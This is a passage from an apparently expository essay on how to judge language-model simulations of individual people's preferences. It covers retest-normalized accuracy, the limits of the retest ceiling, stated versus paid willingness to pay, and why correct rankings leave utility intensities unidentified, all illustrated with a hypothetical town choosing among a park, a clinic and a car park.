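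The results were probably good partly because the inputs were close to the questions. The interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. The model's strength seems to matter less, since an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 69.0 percent with the same inputs and no extra training. Predictions of personality traits also improved, from a correlation of 0.73 using demographics to 0.86 using the interview and survey, compared with 0.95 for the participants' own retest. Predictions of choices in economic games did not improve.

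When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, leaving about 24 minutes' worth, agreement on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. This is encouraging for a town that can spare only 15 minutes per resident.

The Twin-2K-500 dataset shows more clearly how the ratio can make a model look better than it is. Toubia, Gui and colleagues, who built the dataset, questioned participants in four waves and repeated 88 earlier questions in the last one. They compared their twins' accuracy with the accuracy of people's own second answers, and the twins did well by this standard. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the calculation and found that people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The twins scored 72.65, which is 89.0 percent of that, but the item-mean baseline scored 75.56, or 92.6 percent.

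Dividing both scores by the same number moves them closer to 100 but can't change which is higher, so a normalized accuracy should be reported with a baseline, just as a raw accuracy should.

### Why the retest score is not a maximum

A normalized accuracy of 100 percent sounds like perfection, but a model could in principle do better. Take a person's answer to a question, measured from the average answer, and write it as s + e. The stable part s is the same on every occasion, and the noise e is new each time. If the noise is unrelated to s and to the noise on other occasions, the correlation between two rounds of answers is

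r = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(e)],

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. For 49 questions in Twin-2K-500, with a median of about four weeks between rounds, Ahn and colleagues found r = 0.612.

A predictor that matched s exactly would still not predict the noise in the person's answer. Its squared correlation with that answer, which is the share of the variance it explains, would be r, or 61.2 percent. The person's earlier answer is a worse predictor because it also contains noise. Its correlation with the later answer is r, so it explains r², or about 37 percent, of the variance. Averaging several earlier answers would cancel some of their noise. Under the same assumptions, the average of two would explain about 46 percent and the average of ten about 58 percent.

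The perfect predictor would reach a correlation of √0.612 = 0.78, while the earlier answer reaches 0.61. Dividing the first by the second would give the perfect predictor a "normalized" score of 128 percent, so a correlation should be divided by √r, not by r. Park and colleagues apply a correction of this kind, due to Spearman, to survey questions with ordered answers, where the participants' retest correlation was 0.76. Correcting for inconsistency in both the people's and the model's answers raises the correlation between them from 0.64 to 0.74.

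The same thing happens with choices between two options. Suppose Ana picks the park over the clinic 86 percent of the time, and each choice is independent of the last. Two of her choices agree if both are for the park or both are for the clinic, which has a probability of

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76.

A model that always predicts the park is right 86 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 113 percent.

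You can't work out a predictor's maximum accuracy just from knowing that someone agrees with themselves 76 percent of the time. That person might answer 52 percent of the questions identically every time and toss a coin for the rest, since 0.52 + 0.48/2 = 0.76. The best predictor of their answers would then be right only 76 percent of the time. Two rounds of answers can't distinguish them from someone more predictable with the same retest score, so you don't know how far above that score a predictor could get, if at all.

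These derivations depend on the noise being independent between the two answers. People who remember their first answer and repeat it, or who are in the same passing mood both times, will look more stable than they are. The retest score could then be higher than any predictor could reach without access to the memory or the mood.

### How much of the difference between people is stable

The retest also shows that 61.2 percent of the variation around the average answers in Twin-2K-500 is stable. The twins' predictions explained 5.28 percent of the total variation, which is about 9 percent of the stable, predictable part, even though their normalized accuracy was 89 percent. Of the variation they failed to explain, about 56 percentage points were stable differences between people and about 39 were noise.

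Ahn and colleagues divided the stable part in two. If Ana consistently rated everything in town ten points higher than her neighbours did, that would be a person signal. If she had no such general tendency but consistently rated the market 20 points below the average, that would be a person-by-question signal. Ahn and colleagues then estimated how much of each signal could be recovered from a person's earlier answer to the same question, which the model never saw, and from the model's prediction.

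| Part of the variation around the average answer | Share of the variation | Recovered from the earlier answer | Recovered by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-question signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | | |

The person signal hardly matters when a town adds up scores to choose a proposal. Raising all of Ana's scores by ten points adds ten to every proposal's total, so the same proposal wins. Only the person-by-question signal can change the result. It is about 8.5 times as large as the person signal, but the model recovers a much smaller fraction of it.

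The model predicted answers to the ten policy questions much better than answers to most others. Noise doesn't explain the difference, since the stable signal was about the same size in both sets. The model recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-question signal on the policy questions (13.4 points out of 55.7) and less than 1 percent on 29 questions outside that task (0.4 points out of 49.7). Either the records contain little that bears on those other questions, or the model fails to use what they contain. Even a town that asked only about policies would miss about three-quarters of what is particular to each resident's answers.

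Participants in the 19 later studies answered each question only once, so nobody can directly measure the noise in their answers. If their answers were as stable as those in Twin-2K-500, the twins with full records recovered about 9 percent of the person-by-question signal in the later studies. That is a large assumption, because many of these studies asked for reactions to unfamiliar situations.

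### Ten sessions of the same choices

Two rounds give people one chance to change their answer. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers repeated six of the pairs in every session, reordering the patients and their features to make the repetition harder to notice. They designed three of these pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion.

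In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they would be able to work. Patient A received 52.9 percent of the choices.

The larger study analysed 52 participants. On the easy pairs, participants made their own usual choice at least 99 percent of the time on average. On the divisive pairs, the averages were 85.8, 86.4 and 87.9 percent, so about one answer in eight differed from the person's usual choice. In the smaller study, with 19 participants, the average was 89.7 percent on the one pair that actually divided opinion. The paper's abstract gives an average instability of around 10 to 18 percent on controversial cases, a slightly wider range than the 10 to 14 percent in the individual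 cases.

People varied widely around these averages. Five of the 52 never changed their answer on the six pairs, while others split their choices on a divisive pair almost evenly. The low scores are weaker evidence of a preference than they look, because the measure counts whichever option the person chose more often. Pairs appeared up to 20 times in the larger study, and someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 59 percent on average.

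Participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness does not seem to be the cause. For the pair described above, those answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the changes either, since the patients in one easy pair differed on all five features and participants still made their usual choice 99 percent of the time.

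Consistency did depend on how close the two patients were in the participant's own judgment. The researchers estimated the weight each participant gave to each feature and used these weights to calculate a total for each patient. On the divisive pairs, people were more consistent when the two totals were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This may overstate the link, because the weights come partly from the same answers, and wavering over a pair would itself pull the estimated totals together. But it fits the results of the heart-transplant study, where most of the prediction errors were on pairs with similar estimated totals.

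This is a problem for estimating utilities because, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, difficult cases are the most informative about how someone decides. If Ana chooses the clinic over the car park every time, we learn that the clinic is worth more to her, but not whether its utility is 60 or 90. To find that out, we would have to ask her to choose between the clinic and lotteries that she finds about equally good, and those are the choices she is least likely to repeat.

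Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether the estimates were stable. They fitted a separate statistical model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same participant from different sessions agreed on 79.6 percent of pairs on average. Models of different participants, each fitted to all of that person's sessions, agreed on 73.4 percent. The researchers also simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, and models of the same simulated participant from different sessions agreed on 88.6 percent. So a good part of the disagreement between sessions probably comes from having few answers to fit rather than from people changing their minds.

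The town could do something similar by interviewing Ana twice, building a row of utilities from each interview, and checking whether the clinic's utility is near 60 both times. If it is 60 the first time and 90 the second, her row is too unstable to decide a close vote, even if it predicts her other answers well.

### What a changed answer can mean

Suppose Ana chooses the park in March and the clinic in April. She may have misread the question or been in an odd mood, in which case the two answers are noisy measurements of one preference and the town should average several of them. If she instead learned in between that the clinic would have a paediatrician, her March answer was accurate at the time and the town should use the later one. Or she may have no settled preference between the two, and any confident estimate of her utility for either would be made up.

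Two rounds can't separate these explanations, because they all produce one answer followed by a different one. A longer series can help if the researcher looks at the order of the answers. If Ana chooses the park eight times out of ten, with the two clinic choices scattered through the series, noise is the more likely explanation. If she chooses the park eight times and then the clinic twice, she may have changed her mind. Boerstler and colleagues' measure of stability gives 80 percent in both cases, because it counts the choices but ignores their order.

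Ana may remember her answers if the second round comes ten minutes after the first, and her circumstances may have changed if it comes a year later. No single interval avoids both problems, but comparing several can separate noise from lasting change. If her answers agree as well after six months as after two weeks, the disagreement is probably noise, but if agreement keeps falling as the interval grows, her preferences are probably drifting. Park and colleagues used an interval of two weeks, and Twin-2K-500 used one of about four. With only one interval, any real change of mind counts as noise, so some of the 38.8 percent in Ahn and colleagues' table may reflect learning.

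The time between repeated questions is less useful for telling noise from a lack of preference, because a person with no preference may waver at the same rate for months. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some of their participants may have been indifferent between patients with similar totals. An indifferent person can choose differently on different days while following the same strategy throughout. Letting participants call the two patients equal would help identify such people.

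A small improvement to one option offers a further check. If Ana really values the park and the clinic equally, adding a drinking fountain to the park should make her choose the park fairly regularly. If she goes on wavering, she may be unable to compare the two precisely, and then a single number for each misdescribes her. (She might also waver because the fountain is worth less to her than the noise in her answers, so the improvement has to be large enough to notice.)

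Consistent answers can still be biased. The student whom Lichtenstein interviewed would pass a retest in either format, even though his prices and choices contradicted each other. A retest shows whether a method gives the same answer again, and a bias present both times will make the answers more consistent.

### Consistency that is not the person's

Language models can be retested too, and the result is easy to mistake for a measure of human reliability. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas, each from the recorded attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. Two models answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. One of them, GPT-5-mini, answered every question three times in separate runs for 1,000 of the personas.

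GPT-5-mini's run-to-run reliability was 0.825, so 82.5 percent of the variance in its answers came from differences between personas that persisted across runs. This is higher than the 0.612 for people in Twin-2K-500, though that figure comes from other questions and a somewhat different calculation. But GPT-5-mini's answers correlated only 0.26 with those of the real people behind the personas. A regression trained on human answers with the same attributes reached 0.44.

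The model gave mostly consistent answers about what a typical person with the given attributes would think. On interest in politics, it answered "quite interested" for 88.6 percent of personas, compared with only 33.2 percent of the real participants. Two runs for the same persona matched 92.1 percent of the time on this question. This match rate doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because a program that always answered "quite interested" would match every time.

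Suchecki and Florès distinguish the model's reliability from the people's. The model's reliability indicates how much a user could gain by averaging many runs. By the square-root correction above, GPT-5-mini's correlation with the real people would rise from 0.26 to about 0.29 if its answers didn't vary between runs. Averaging can't fix the remaining error, because the model is wrong about the people. Its random variation also doesn't reproduce the variety among real people with the same profile, since the variance between runs was only 12 percent of the human variance that the profiles left unexplained.

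*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), a market-research study by the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, reports that its method achieves 90 percent of human test–retest reliability. Readers could make a different mistake with this figure. The data come from 57 surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 participants in total. Each participant rated a single product from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to buy it.

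The researchers gave a language model each participant's demographic details and had it write a short reply to the question about buying the product. Software then compared the reply with five reference statements, one for each rating on the scale, and converted the similarities into a probability for each rating. The researchers averaged the ratings for each product and correlated the model's 57 averages with the human ones.

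No participant in the study answered twice, so the researchers simulated a retest. They split each survey's participants into two random halves and correlated the product averages of one half with those of the other, repeating this 2,000 times. The 90 percent figure is the correlation between model and humans divided by the correlation between the two halves. It measures how well the model distinguishes more popular products from less popular ones. A model that gave every participant the correct average for their product would score extremely well, even though its answers would contain no information about how individuals differ from that average.

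One result in the study shows how little the measure depends on individual answers. When the researchers asked the models directly for a number, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5. The models still reached about 80 percent because they gave their occasional 2s and 4s to roughly the right products.

The divisor is also too small to be a true maximum. Each half's average contains sampling noise, so a predictor that gave the products' exact popularity would match either half better than the halves match each other, and it would score above 100 percent.

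A result like this would still be useful evidence for a town that only needs to know which of many proposals is most popular, if it carried over to proposals like the town's. It might not carry over even to other consumer products, because the researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys.

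## Comparing estimates with choices that have real consequences

So far the town has checked its model only against what residents said. Ana can rate the park at 100 on a form, and do it again two weeks later, without giving anything up. The town also wants to know whether she would accept a higher levy to get the park, and her ratings may be a poor guide to that, even if the model predicts both of them correctly.

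An incentivized choice has real consequences for the person making it. If Ana says she would pay $8 for a mug, she may have to hand over the money and take the mug home. Economists generally trust such choices more than survey answers, and real payments are their usual benchmark for criterion validity. A hypothetical question gives people no reason to think about what else they could buy with the money, and they can give a generous-sounding answer without paying anything. These problems are a bigger worry than people lying in surveys.

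### A procedure that rewards honest prices

An ordinary purchase reveals little. If Ana buys a mug for $5, it is worth at least $5 to her, but it could be worth $6 or $50. Asking for her maximum and then charging it doesn't help, because she would do better by naming less. Becker, DeGroot and Marschak found a way around this in *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), with a procedure in which the buyer's bid does not set the price. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, describes a typical version:

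1. The buyer states the most they would pay.
2. A computer draws a price at random, in this case between $0 and $15.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the buyer gets the item and pays the drawn price. Otherwise they get nothing and pay nothing.

Suppose the mug is worth $8 to Ana. This is what she gains at four possible prices:

| Price drawn | If she bids $6 | If she bids $8 | If she bids $10 |
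|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $7 | 0 (no purchase) | $1 | $1 |
| $9 | 0 (no purchase) | 0 (no purchase) | −$1 |
| $12 | 0 (no purchase) | 0 (no purchase) | 0 (no purchase) |

The mug is worth $8 to her, and no other bid would leave her better off than $8, whatever the price. Bidding $10 changes the outcome only if the price falls between $8 and $10, and then she pays more than the mug is worth to her. If she bids $6 and the price falls between $6 and $8, she misses a purchase that would have left her better off.

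The margin is thin, though. If every price from $0 to $15 is equally likely, her average gain from a bid of b is

(8b − b²/2) / 15,

which comes to $2.13 for a bid of $8 and $2.00 for a bid of either $6 or $10. An error of d dollars costs her d²/30 on average, so missing by a dollar costs about 3 cents. Someone who finds it tiring to work out an exact value has little reason to try. (The same formula could score a model that bids on Ana's behalf: a bid $4 off would cost her 53 cents on average, four times as much as a bid $2 off.)

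The incentive also disappears if nobody carries out the purchases. In Karim's experiment, 117 Americans rated texts by four language models and then bid up to $15 from a bonus for access to the model they preferred. They knew the rules of the procedure, but no purchase or payment followed from their bids, so Karim calls the bids hypothetical or weakly incentivized. Such bids would look the same as real ones in the data, so a researcher who wants to validate a model against paid choices has to check whether the purchases were carried out as well as which procedure the study used.

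### How far stated and real payments differ

Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, pooled experiments that measured both and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about three on average. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, found a median ratio of stated to actual values of about 1.4 in a much larger collection. A few experiments with very large gaps can raise an average much more than a median, so 1.4 is probably the better guide to a typical study.

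Even the smaller figure could change a decision. Suppose the park would cost each household $40, and residents say it is worth $50 to them on average. Dividing $50 by 1.4 gives about $36, and dividing it by three gives about $17, so the park is not worth its cost in either case. A model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would still estimate the park's value at $50, which would appear to justify building it.

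If everyone overstated everything by the same factor, comparisons between outcomes would not change, since multiplying all of a person's values by 1.4 is a positive affine transformation. But List and Gallet found more overstatement for public goods than for private ones. Suppose a resident says she would pay $60 a year for the park and $50 for a reserved parking space. If she overstates the park by a factor of 2 and the space by a factor of 1.25, their real values to her are $30 and $40, so she prefers the space. The town can't correct her answers by dividing them by a published ratio, because that ratio describes a typical experiment and hers may differ.

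All of this applies to a model validated only on survey answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built digital twins of 500 participants in a long-running German household panel and had the twins answer 183 held-out questions. The best accuracy, as a share of the scale, was 78.8 percent, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, far above the 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found in their 19 new studies. Kinzinger and Hartmann present this as good news for market research, and it may be, but they tested the twins only against survey answers, while firms do market research to find out who will buy.

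### The same people, playing for money

Park and colleagues came closer to the test the town needs, because they predicted the incentivized choices of the people they had interviewed. Their 1,052 participants made five choices in four well-known games:

- In the dictator game, a player divides $5 between themselves and a stranger.
- In the trust game, one player sends some of $3 to another. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to send back. Participants made a choice in each role.
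- In the public goods game, four players each have $4 and decide how much to put into a pot, which doubles and pays out equally. A contributed dollar returns 50 cents to the contributor and gives 50 cents to each of the others.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. With the payoffs in this study, cooperating always costs a player $2 and gains their partner $4.

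Participants knew that one of their five choices would determine a bonus of up to $10, but they didn't know which. The researchers had picked the dictator game at random beforehand, and they later paired the participants and paid them according to that game. The other four choices earned nothing, but since participants couldn't know this when they played, they had equal reason to take all five choices seriously.

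The researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions missed.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Average choice in each game, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on interviews and survey answers | 0.24 |
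| The participant's own choices two weeks later | 0.21 |

The interview and survey answers that raised agreement on attitude questions from 60 to 73 percent did not improve the predictions here. The differences among the three Claude rows are small enough to be due to chance, and none of those predictions is clearly more accurate than predicting the average for everyone.

The fine-tuned model looks better, but Park and colleagues report that it gave nearly everyone the same answer. It could still beat the average because another constant guess can have a lower absolute error. If 70 percent of players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, predicting 0.7 for everyone produces an average error of 0.42, while predicting that everyone cooperates produces 0.30. So the model could have a low error in the games without knowing anything about individuals.

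Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a different figure from the study, a normalized score of 0.66 for the games. That score comes from the original analysis, which gave GPT-4o the interviews. The normalized score with Claude Opus 5.5 is 0.48, but the raw correlations are close, at 0.51 for GPT-4o and 0.48 for Claude. The normalized score can change a lot when the predictions hardly change, because the study calculates each person's consistency from only five choices. The correlation also measures how well the model predicts differences across games within each person, which is easier than predicting differences between people, and the model did better on this measure with demographics alone (0.56) than with the interview.

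Part of the error came from the simulated players being too rational. On average, their choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most money, and more detailed information about the person didn't reduce this bias. After fine-tuning, the model erred in the opposite direction and contributed more than people did.

The games in the study differed from the survey questions in subject and format as well as in payment, and nobody played them for imaginary money, so the results don't establish that language models can predict what people say but not what they do. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what values they profess, but not how far people keep to those values when they have material incentives not to. Giving the same participants paid and unpaid versions of the same choice would help test this explanation. If the model predicted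 the unpaid version much better, payment would be the likely reason.

### Populations in new games

Results are more encouraging when a model predicts the behaviour of a population. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, designed a family of 883,320 new games. They gave language-model agents instructions based on theories of strategic behaviour and tuned those instructions on human play in a few related games. In preregistered tests on a random sample of 1,500 of the new games, the agents predicted people's first moves better than standard game theory, a model of players who reason only a few steps ahead, and the same agents without the instructions.

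*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reuses data from this project and describes the games as incentivized. The games are variants of one in which two players each request between 11 and 20 units of money and receive that amount, plus a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player. A prediction here is good if it accurately forecasts how many people will request 17 or 18, even if it doesn't identify which people.

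Na and colleagues tested simulations on these games, public goods games and three-way bargaining, all incentivized. An AI system scored people from 0 to 10 on behavioural traits using records of their earlier play, and another model used those profiles to simulate new games. Simulations with a single well-chosen trait in the profile matched the real distribution of results more closely than simulations without a profile, and adding more traits gave no clear further benefit. The new games had different players, so, as Na and colleagues state, they did not test whether a profile predicts the behaviour of the person it describes.

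They found that profiles from one family of games gave uneven results in another, and sometimes made predictions worse than using no profile. So even if a model predicted what Ana would pay for convenient test items such as mugs and chocolate, the town would need separate evidence that it could predict what she would give up for a clinic.

### Amounts that nobody paid

In *Pay What LLM Wants*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) wanted to study identifiable individuals' economic decisions rather than their attitudes. Their participants, 522 Koreans in their thirties, read about an art exhibition and a concert, then said whether they would attend at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would then pay. These were answers to scenarios, and the study reports no payments.

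Three models, all since superseded, received each person's answers to 65 background questions. They predicted the exact amount in 4 to 34 percent of cases, depending on the model and the setup, and got all of a person's answers right less than 5 percent of the time. An exact match is a harsh standard, since a prediction of 10,000 won is equally wrong whether the person answered 11,000 or 50,000.

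The yes-or-no question about attending at a price participants could choose is more informative. The study's percentages imply that 409 of the 522 participants said yes to the concert and 327 to the exhibition, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 78 percent of the time for the concert and 63 percent for the exhibition. GPT-4o was right 57 percent of the time for the concert and 68 percent for the exhibition. When Choi and colleagues inserted each person's real answers to the preceding questions, its accuracy rose to 70 and 76 percent. With or without those answers, GPT-4o was more accurate than the simple rule for the exhibition but less accurate for the concert.

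The models did somewhat better on group patterns, such as whether people with more education or higher incomes offered more. When given participants' real earlier answers, Llama 3.2 got the direction of 86 percent of these relationships right, while guessing would get about half right. But with the same setup, it reproduced the full set of answers for fewer than 1 percent of participants.

Even real payments would not have measured the maximum each person would pay. Someone who values a concert at $40 and may choose any price can pay $15 and keep the difference. How much they offer depends on their sense of fairness and who is watching, as well as how much they want to hear the music. A model could estimate Ana's willingness to pay perfectly and still mispredict what she pays in this kind of test.

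### Agreement with a published average

Some researchers compare a model's choices with published human values instead of collecting new ones. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose between hotel rooms for a user they knew nothing about. Each of the 240 questions described two rooms that differed in features such as the view, the floor and the price. A statistical model then estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices. If access to the hotel club affects choices as much as a HK$437 price cut, the implied willingness to pay for it is HK$437.

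| Feature (HK$ per night) | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| Each floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Better minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

All three models valued the club and free cancellation far more than people did, and the view and higher floors less. The models' values also changed a lot with how the rooms were presented. Swapping the order of the two rooms cut Llama's value for the view from 511 to 193 and raised GPT-4o's from 116 to 365. Removing a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved every model's value for the club, so a hotel could influence an assistant built on such a model by writing more about what it wants to sell.

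Information about the user produced even larger swings. Including three past bookings in which the user chose the more expensive room multiplied the estimated value of club access by between 6 and 10. When the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, Gemini's choices implied that club access was worth HK$92,562 a night, in a hotel whose most expensive room cost HK$3,200. Willingness to pay is calculated by dividing by the effect of price, so the estimate becomes very large when price barely affects a model's choices. For a student on a tight budget, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so no value could be calculated.

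The models' choices involved no real money, and the human averages come from a choice study for one mid-sized hotel in Hong Kong. Reusens and colleagues treat these averages as a reference point, not as the truth. A model could match every figure in the last column and still be wrong about every guest. For example, a guest who would pay nothing for the club and one who would pay HK$874 also average HK$437. The average may also come from people unlike the model's users, or from a time when prices were different. A published figure may also have been in a model's training data, a risk that Na and colleagues reduced by using experiments released after their models' knowledge cutoffs. Predicting a particular guest's later choices avoids all of these problems.

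### What a payment can get wrong

The amount people will pay for something depends on how much money they have as well as how much they value it. An $8 bid is a bigger sacrifice for someone with $20 left until payday than for someone with a full bank account, so payments are a questionable way to compare how strongly different people want something.

People also make mistakes when real money is at stake. The MBA students' social security numbers swayed their offers for keyboards and wine, even though they stood a real chance of having to buy at those prices. A model that predicted their offers perfectly would include the effect of the digits, which the town presumably wouldn't want in its votes.

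Self-control raises a different problem. A smoker who is trying to quit may pay $12 for a packet on a bad evening, yet sincerely say in a survey that she would rather cigarettes were harder to buy. The purchase better predicts what she will do next Friday. But if the town is trying to estimate what residents would want after reflection, her survey answer may be the better guide, and a model that failed to predict the purchase might give the more useful estimate.

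People may also not yet know what something is worth to them. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, analyse buyers who could learn the value of an unfamiliar product, but only by taking time or effort to do so. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure rewards these buyers for honestly reporting their current guess but gives them little reason to improve it. Camara and colleagues prove that the resulting estimates can be worse than those a researcher with the buyers' shared background knowledge could have made without running the experiment.

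Their remedy is to have participants first bet on what the average bid will be, with large prizes for accuracy. If others have researched the product, researching it yourself helps you predict their bids, so the betting gives people a reason to learn about it. In the best case, the average bid approaches the average value that informed people would report. In the worst case, it is no less accurate than the estimate the researcher would have made without an experiment. This guarantee covers only the average. Individual errors cancel out across many people but remain in each person's bid, so the town could not use the betting stage to check whether the model's number for Ana is right.

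### Outcomes that no one can buy alone

The vacant plot poses a more basic difficulty because nobody can sell Ana a park of her own. If the town builds one, Ben can use it too. If the town charges residents what they bid, Ana can bid low and still use a park her neighbours paid for. If residents don't have to pay their bids, she can name an enormous figure. Most paid tests therefore use private goods like mugs, which are the wrong kind of good for checking estimates about public decisions.

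A vote with a compulsory levy avoids much of this. Suppose the town holds a single vote on whether to build the park and charge every household $40. If the park is worth $55 to Ana, she gains $15 if it is built. If her vote has probability π of deciding the outcome, voting yes instead of no is worth $15π to her, which is positive for any π above zero. If π is zero, both answers are equally good for her, and she has no reason to think about the question.

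Carson, Groves and List (2014) develop this argument for surveys in *Consequentiality*. If respondents believe that their answers might count and that they might have to pay, their best strategy on a single yes-or-no question is to answer honestly, even though no money changes hands on the day. Carson, Groves and List also ran a field experiment that varied the chance that a vote would be binding. Votes with some chance of counting resembled votes that were certain to count, while purely hypothetical votes differed. This weakens the case for dismissing all survey answers as uninformative. The town is well placed to benefit because it can truthfully tell residents that it will use their answers.

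The argument depends on the form of the question. With three proposals on the ballot, Ana might vote for the clinic to stop the car park, even though she prefers the park. Ratings are more open to this kind of strategy. If she honestly gives the park 100 and the clinic 60, the park leads by 200 to 180. If she suspects that the race is close, she can rate the clinic at 0 and cut its total to 120. The more she believes that her ratings matter, the more reason she has to exaggerate. People answer a yes-or-no vote more honestly when it has consequences, but they may be less honest in the 0-to-100 ratings that the town adds up.

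The town could still check those scores against a vote. It could have the model score "park, with a $40 levy" and "no park, no levy" for Ana, then see whether she votes for the option with the higher score. That vote would show only whether the park is worth more or less than $40 to her, so the town would need votes at several prices, or on several projects, to learn much about any one resident.

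There is also direct evidence that survey choices can resemble binding votes. Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents, and voters received a leaflet describing each applicant. In *Validating Vignette and Conjoint Survey Experiments Against Real-World Behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave people from the same population similar descriptions of hypothetical applicants and asked whom they would accept. They compared how much each characteristic, such as country of origin, affected support in the survey and in the real votes. In the most accurate survey format, where respondents compared two applicants side by side, the effects were on average within about two percentage points of those in the real votes.

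Nobody in that survey had anything at stake, and people have reason to hide their prejudices on this subject, so this is a strong result for hypothetical questions. But a researcher can't assume that every survey would do as well, because other formats matched the votes less closely. Because the ballots were secret, the comparison covers only the average effect of each characteristic on a whole electorate. It can't show whether a given respondent would have voted the way they answered. To learn that about individual residents like Ana, the town would have to find some who are willing to let it record how they vote when the vote counts.

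## Why correct rankings do not show that intensities are correct

Suppose the town learns how Ana votes in a vote that counts, and the model predicts her choice correctly in every pairing of the park, the clinic and the car park. The model then has her ranking right, but its estimate of 60 for the clinic could still be badly wrong, because any number between 0 and 100 would have given the same predictions.

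The same holds for utilities in general. Let u be a person's utility function and f any increasing function, so that larger inputs always give larger outputs. Then

f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) > u(y).

Someone who always picks the outcome with the higher utility makes the same choices whether her utilities are u or f(u), for any strictly increasing function f. Perfect accuracy in predicting choices between outcomes that are certain therefore doesn't show which utilities are correct, and adding more such choices to the test doesn't help. This is harmless if f is a positive affine transformation, but most increasing functions stretch some differences and shrink others, so the utility of Ana's clinic could be 5 or 95.

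Predicting ratings instead of choices gives only limited help in checking intensities. If Ana "agrees" with building a clinic and "strongly agrees" with building a park, a model can predict both answers correctly, but someone still has to decide how much stronger the second answer is than the first. *Hidden Distances* (2026), a study of websites that advise voters on which party to choose, uses the same spacing between answers for every voter and every issue. It acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, since different voters may perceive the distances very differently.

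### A bargain that goes wrong with every ranking right

Dora and Eli, two of Ana's neighbours, share a strip of land and must agree on one of three uses for it, A, B or C. If they don't agree, the land stays empty, which is worth 0 to each of them. They use the Nash bargaining rule, which John Nash proposed in 1950. For each use, the rule multiplies Dora's gain compared with leaving the land empty by Eli's, and it picks the use with the largest product. The example is invented, so we can choose their true utilities and compare them with a model's estimates.

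| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora's true utility | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Eli's true utility | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Product | 0.20 | **0.49** | 0.25 |
| Model's estimate for Dora | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Model's estimate for Eli | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.09 | **0.25** |

With the true utilities, B wins. The model gets four of the six numbers right and puts B at 0.3 for both people. Its estimates still rank A above B above C for Dora and the reverse for Eli, so it would pass any test of their choices between the three. But with these estimates C wins, and Dora gets an outcome worth 0.25 to her instead of one worth 0.7. C also wins with any other shared estimate for B below 0.5.

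The result is worse in one respect if Dora and Eli can also agree on a lottery, because both of them would rather have B than the outcome Nash's solution selects. A lottery that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, is worth 0.25 + 0.75p to Dora and 1 − 0.8p to Eli. With the mistaken numbers, Nash's solution selects the lottery that makes the product of these values largest. This happens at p = 11/24, or about 0.46, where the lottery is worth about 0.59 to Dora and 0.63 to Eli. A smaller error is enough to cause this than when lotteries are unavailable, because any shared estimate for B below about 0.61 makes some lottery between A and C appear better for both. With the true utilities, the solution would have picked B even with lotteries available.

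### Which errors matter to which rule

Suppose the model's only mistake is to triple all of Eli's utilities, giving him 0.6, 2.1 and 3. Every product also triples, so B still wins under Nash's solution. The true totals are 1.2, 1.4 and 1.25, which favour B, but tripling Eli's utilities changes them to 1.6, 2.8 and 3.25, which favour C. Unlike Nash's solution, a rule that adds utilities depends on the unit of each person's scale.

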